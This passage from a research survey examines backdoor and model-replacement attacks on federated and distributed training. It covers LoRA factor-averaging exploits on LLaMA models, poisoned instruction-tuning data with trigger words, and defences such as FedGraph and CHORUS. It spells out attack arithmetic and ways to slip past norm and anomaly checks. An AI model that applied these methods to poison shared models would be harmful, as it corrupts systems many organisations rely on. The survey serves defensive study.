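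The three successful pairs also lowered accuracy, by five to ten percentage points from the 84.6% the model reached with eight attackers and no defence. FLAME gave the most protection but the lowest accuracy, which fell to 70.1% with non-IID data.

With eight attackers, ordinary model replacement had a success rate of only 3.9% under FLAME with fine-tuning and 3.3% under Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning. The rate was 21.7% under Krum with fine-tuning, even though the attack did not adapt to the defence. The scaled updates may have formed a tight cluster, as they did in Dao and colleagues' tests of Krum.

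### Whether the gap is closed

The three successful pairs support the conjecture but do not prove it, because they were tested against one set of attacks and a better attack might succeed. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on the filter combined with fine-tuning, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation that the filter will accept. If so, they do not need to design a separate attack on the pair.

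That step assumes that deviation alone decides whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. The 2020 experiments on rare inputs give reason to doubt this, because fine-tuning is a form of honest training and 2,000 typical images would contain few examples like those Wang and colleagues used. Fenaux and colleagues report no test with such inputs or with an attack trained to survive both stages. Their evidence comes from two image datasets, and they leave text to future work.

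The server also needs clean data, 20 times as much as in most FLTrust tests. Hu and colleagues criticize FLTrust because keeping a dataset on the server contradicts federated learning's purpose of protecting privacy, and the same objection applies here. An operator could use public data or volunteers' data, but the experiments drew the clean images from the same source as the clients' images. FLTrust's results with biased data suggest that the combined defences could work less well if the server's data doesn't match the clients' data, although nobody has tested this.

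The attacker in these tests is also much stronger than most real ones, because it sees all the honest updates before sending its own. That would normally require access to the server or its connections. A defence that works against this attacker should also stop weaker ones, but a defence that fails may still stop an attacker who has to guess the honest updates.

The number of attackers matters even more. If one client in 20 were an attacker, the network behind the Japanese keyboard model would contain nearly 1.8 million attacking phones, 500 times as many as Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. The table of broken defences is therefore poor evidence about large phone networks.

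A system that lets anyone register could be more exposed, because an attacker can add fake clients without taking over real ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices a fake client at $1 and a compromised one at $100. In its tests, 179 fake clients alongside 3,400 honest ones made up 5% of the total and lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points under norm bounding. The same share of compromised clients lowered it by 3.0 points but cost $17,000. The tests did not measure backdoors. At $1 each, enough fake clients to make up 5% of the Japanese network would cost about $1.9 million, and the attacker would have to add 1.9 million phones without the operator noticing.

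The results are more worrying for networks of only a few institutions. One compromised hospital in a network of four is 25% of the clients, and 20% (four of 20) was enough to break every defence tested on its own. The combined defences withstood 40%, but in a network of 20 clients. In a network of four, FLAME would need three hospitals with similar updates to form a cluster, and one honest hospital with unusual patients could prevent that.

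Most of these defences also require the server to read individual updates. To keep updates hidden, an operator could run FLAME on Zhang and colleagues' two-server system. With one server, the easiest pair to use is norm bounding with fine-tuning, because clients can prove the size of their updates without revealing them and the server fine-tunes only the global model. Adding fine-tuning raised the number of attackers needed to break norm bounding from one to four.

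## 2025 and 2026: Averaging in language-model training

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers or small word predictors, but averaging is now also used to train large language models. Organisations that cannot pool their documents fine-tune a shared model together, each continuing to train a finished model on its own text. Some developers also pre-train a model from scratch at several distant sites, which periodically average their results. The 2017 lemma holds for any weighted average, so in principle scaling works in both settings. The practical effect of scaling depends on what the server averages and who can take part.

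### Averaging two thin matrices

Fine-tuning every parameter of a large model is expensive. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model and trains only a small add-on, called an adapter. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, give the formula. In place of a frozen weight matrix W₀, the adapted model uses

W = W₀ + c · B · A

Here c is a fixed constant, B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide matrix with r rows. The number r is the adapter's rank. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 parameters instead of a million. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 16.8 million trainable parameters in its adapter for a Llama 2 model with 6.7 billion parameters.

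Clients send only A and B, and many systems average the two separately. This gives a different result from averaging the products. Suppose both matrices have a single entry and c is 1. One client sends B = 1 and A = 3, and another sends B = 3 and A = 1. Each client's product would change the frozen weight by 3, so the average change should also be 3. But the server averages the factors to B = 2 and A = 2, which changes the weight by 4.

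The server still takes a plain weighted average of each factor, so the replacement formula applies to each one. An attacker who wants the factors B_X and A_X sends the updates (B_X − B)/a and (A_X − A)/a. If the honest updates to both factors roughly cancel, the new global factors are close to B_X and A_X, and their product is close to B_X A_X. With ten equally weighted clients and global factors of 2 and 2, an attacker who wants 3 and 3 sends an update of 10 for each, and the product rises from 4 to 9. Misjudging a can cause a larger error than it would if the server averaged products. If the attacker takes a to be half its true value and sends 20 for each factor, the factors become 4 and 4 and the product is 16. Averaging products would have given 14.

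If the server clips the update to each factor at a bound M, one client can move each factor by at most a · M per round, which prevents a sudden jump. But the effect on the model also depends on the factors already in place:

(B + ΔB)(A + ΔA) − BA = ΔB · A + B · ΔA + ΔB · ΔA

With M = 0.6 and a = 1/10, an attacker can raise each factor by 0.06. If the factors are 2 and 2, their product rises from 4 to 4.24. If they are 8 and 0.5, it rises from 4 to 4.51, although the two models behaved identically before the attack. A bound on the factors therefore does not set a fixed bound on the change in the model.

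A norm check also does not measure how the factors combine. Factors of 2 and 2 give 4, while 2 and −2 have the same sizes but give −4. A server that receives individual updates can multiply each client's factors and check the product. Biswas and colleagues did this when they adapted the direction filter AlignIns, because different pairs of factors can give the same product. Under secure aggregation, the server obtains only the sum of each factor across clients, so it cannot compute any client's product.

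Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, showed that attackers can exploit this gap. Their malicious clients sent factors that each resembled honest ones but whose product pushed the model slightly in a harmful direction every round. They tested the attack on LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, ChatGLM-6B and GPT-2. It passed the anomaly checks they tried. It lowered LLaMA-13B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference answers, from 0.83 to 0.71 and raised LLaMA-7B's factual errors by 833%.

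The attack degraded or biased the models' answers in general, so an operator who tested the model itself could notice it. On ChatGLM, grammar errors rose from 3.9 to 13.3, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 21 to 70. The attack is hard to detect mainly when the server looks only at the factors. It also works without an oversized update, so clipping alone is a poor remedy.

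### Poisoned data on honest clients

An attacker may not need to control a client. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests by using example requests and answers. Organisations often gather these examples from users or public datasets, where outsiders can plant poisoned ones.

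In the tests, ten honest clients trained adapters for Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B on question-answering data for 100 rounds. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a set of nonsense tokens. With 10% of the training examples poisoned, the attack success rate was between 93% and nearly 100%. With 2% poisoned, it still exceeded 70%, and accuracy on clean questions changed little.

No client scaled its update. Averaging ten clients' updates reduces a backdoor component to a tenth of its strength if only one update contains it, but keeps it in full if all ten do. Spreading poisoned examples across clients therefore strengthens the backdoor in the average, as scaling does for a lone attacker. The success rate was below 1% when only one client in ten held poisoned examples, which made up 10% of its data, and above 60% with four such clients.

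Zhao and colleagues conclude that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective against this threat, but their results are more mixed. Krum and FreqFed, a filter that clusters updates by their frequency patterns, kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data. Both failed once most clients held poisoned data, because they rely on the majority of updates being clean.

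The alternative is to clean the data before training. In *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), each client computes the gradient for each of its examples, converts it into frequency components and groups similar examples. The clients send the centres of these groups to the server, which compares them across clients and helps each client recognise its poisoned group. The method found 92% to 100% of poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. An earlier method designed for a single dataset found only 47% to 79% of them when each client ran it alone.

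ProtegoFed relies on clients to clean their own data honestly. A client that intends to send a scaled update can skip this step, so the server still needs a separate defence against malicious clients.

### Defences tested on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters

FedGraph is based on the observation that attackers who share a goal send similar updates, while honest clients' updates vary more. The server measures the cosine similarity between every pair of updates and links the pairs that score above 0.8. It then describes each client by its position in the resulting network, clusters these descriptions and gives outliers no weight.

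Ten clients took part in every round, up to four of them malicious. The attackers tried to make the models insult users, refuse requests, misjudge the sentiment of a sentence or answer harmful questions. When they tried to make Llama 2 insult users, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates on average and wrongly rejected 2.3% of honest ones. FLAME caught 16% and rejected about half of the honest updates, as one would expect if the malicious updates form the tightest cluster.

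Biswas and colleagues tested fine-tuning without a server. Each of 16 organisations exchanged adapters with three neighbours and averaged those three with its own. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger word. Its neighbours absorbed part of the backdoor and passed it on, even though they had no poisoned data.

Their defence, CHORUS, judges how an adapter behaves instead of comparing parameters. In one test, the receiver shows the adapter an example in which a made-up trigger word leads to a refusal, then asks a new question containing that word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal more readily than a clean one, even if the made-up word is not the attacker's. All receivers of the same adapter vote on the result. In the other test, the receivers try to recover a refusal sentence that the adapter has memorised, then measure how much showing it an example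 containing the sentence raises the probability that it produces the sentence. If the adapter has memorised the sentence, the probability hardly changes. A receiver rejects an adapter that fails either test.

The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The FedGraph rates cover five kinds of trigger and the attacks that aimed at insults or refusals. The CHORUS rates cover two datasets and are averages for the attacker's neighbours.

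| Defence | Model | Clients | Attackers | Without defence | With defence | Scaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGraph | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | Up to 4 | 40 to 92 | 0 to 18 | 1.2 |
| FedGraph | Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | Up to 4 | 18 to 85 | 0 to 7 | 1.2 |
| FedGraph | Mistral-7B | 10 | Up to 4 | 7 to 41 | 0 to 5 | 1.2 |
| CHORUS | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16 | 1 | 48 to 53 | 0.2 to 1.9 | None |
| CHORUS | Qwen3-8B | 16 | 1 | 60 to 63 | 0 to 2.2 | None |

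CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters, compared with more than a third for AlignIns. But it made training three to four times slower and checks only for backdoors that cause refusals.

FedGraph's effect on the main task is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 353 with FedGraph and more than 250,000 with plain averaging. Dong and colleagues measured a perplexity of 21 on their unattacked ChatGLM model. The models and texts differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that models trained with FedGraph still wrote poor text.

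### What these tests say about scaling

Scaling updates by a factor of 1.2 falls far short of full replacement. If four of ten participants are attackers with the same target, they move the model 48% of the way to it in one round. For full replacement, each of them would need a factor of 2.5, and a lone attacker would need 10.

Chen and colleagues also tried a scaling factor of 2, and the model collapsed into repeating "2024 2024". They argue that attackers face a trade-off, because a few unscaled updates achieve little and strongly scaled ones ruin the model. They add that the 2018 method of training a model to look normal before scaling it is difficult to apply to language models. The collapse is evidence that crude scaling can easily break an adapter. It is weaker evidence about a single replacement late in training, the most effective kind in 2018, because the attackers in the study's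 main set-up sent scaled updates from the first round onwards.

FedGraph is also weak against lone attackers, which matters for model replacement. It detected them only 30% to 40% of the time, because a lone attacker has no accomplices with similar updates. These misses did little harm in the tests, where a lone attacker succeeded only about 10% of the time even under plain averaging. But FedGraph, like FAROS, averages the accepted updates at their original length, so a lone attacker with a larger scaling factor could have far more effect unless the server also clips updates.

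The same caution applies to CHORUS. Each organisation averages four adapters, so an attacker has an effective weight of one quarter in a neighbour's average and would need to scale its update by a factor of 4 to replace that neighbour's adapter. Biswas and colleagues tested attackers who changed their data and training but did not scale up their updates. A strongly scaled adapter might behave oddly enough to fail the tests, or it might pass and enter the average at full size.

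There is no known published test of full model replacement on a language model with billions of parameters. The arithmetic of averaging is the same at any model size, but experiments have not yet shown how well a replaced language model that large would work or how long its backdoor would last.

### Pre-training at distant sites

Developers usually pre-train a large model in one data centre, where the chips exchange results after every step. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) instead lets separate sites train for many steps between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning. A DiLoCo round is much like a federated one until the sites' changes have been averaged. A second optimiser then uses the average change to update the global model, as *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*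 (2025) explains.

For M sites that start from G and finish with the models G₁ to G_M, the averaging step is

average change = (1/M) · Σ (Gᵢ − G)

If the second optimiser just adds this average to G, the method is federated averaging with a = 1/M. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, note that DiLoCo works much better with momentum, which carries part of each average over into later rounds. An oversized update would therefore keep changing the model after the attacker had left. With a momentum setting of 0.9, the update's total contribution eventually adds up to ten times what it would be at the same learning rate without momentum.

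Douillard and colleagues at Google built their version to survive hardware failures and tested it on models with up to 9 billion parameters. It weights each site partly by the number of tokens (pieces of text) the site reports processing. If a site doubled this number without changing its reported number of steps, its weight before normalisation would quadruple. The system also averages the lengths and directions of the updates separately, so one enormous update would lengthen the combined update without dominating its direction. Neither property matters much for security if one company runs every site, but model replacement becomes a practical concern when outsiders can join.

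Some projects invite outsiders. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register, and participants earned cryptocurrency for useful work. A validator measured how much each sampled contribution reduced the model's error, and the system averaged the contributions of the 15 participants with the best scores. Lidin and colleagues recognised that a participant could still dominate the average by rescaling its contribution, and that one bad submission could do harm before the participant's score fell.

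Lidin and colleagues therefore gave all contributions the same length before averaging them. They expected this to do little harm, because honest contributions should already have similar lengths when participants train on random samples of the same text. After averaging, the system kept only the sign of each parameter's change, so every parameter moved by the same small amount. Together, these steps rule out replacement by a single scaled update, unless the attacker's model is already extremely close to G. They report that equalising the lengths greatly reduced the harm from bad participants, but they give no figures for an attack.

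A later run by the same group trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two earlier runs over the internet, which trained models of 10 and 40 billion parameters and admitted only approved participants. For most of Covenant-72B's training, the system added a plain average of the contributions to the global model, as in federated averaging. It rescaled each contribution relative to the median length so that no participant could dominate with an unusually large one.

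*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which each outside worker holds only some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next worker. Its tests, with models of up to 4 billion parameters and as many as 176 workers, included attackers who multiplied those results by a constant. This can disrupt training, but the replacement formula does not apply because the next worker uses the results directly instead of averaging them.

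Giving all updates equal length does not rule out a slow backdoor in an open run. A participant who stayed among the best 15 throughout the 2025 run would have supplied 6.7% of all contributions. In the 2020 experiments on rare inputs, attackers who supplied 1% inserted a backdoor despite norm clipping. The validator's score measures error on ordinary text, so it would probably not reveal such a backdoor. No published experiment appears to have tested scaled updates or slow backdoors in pre-training at this scale.
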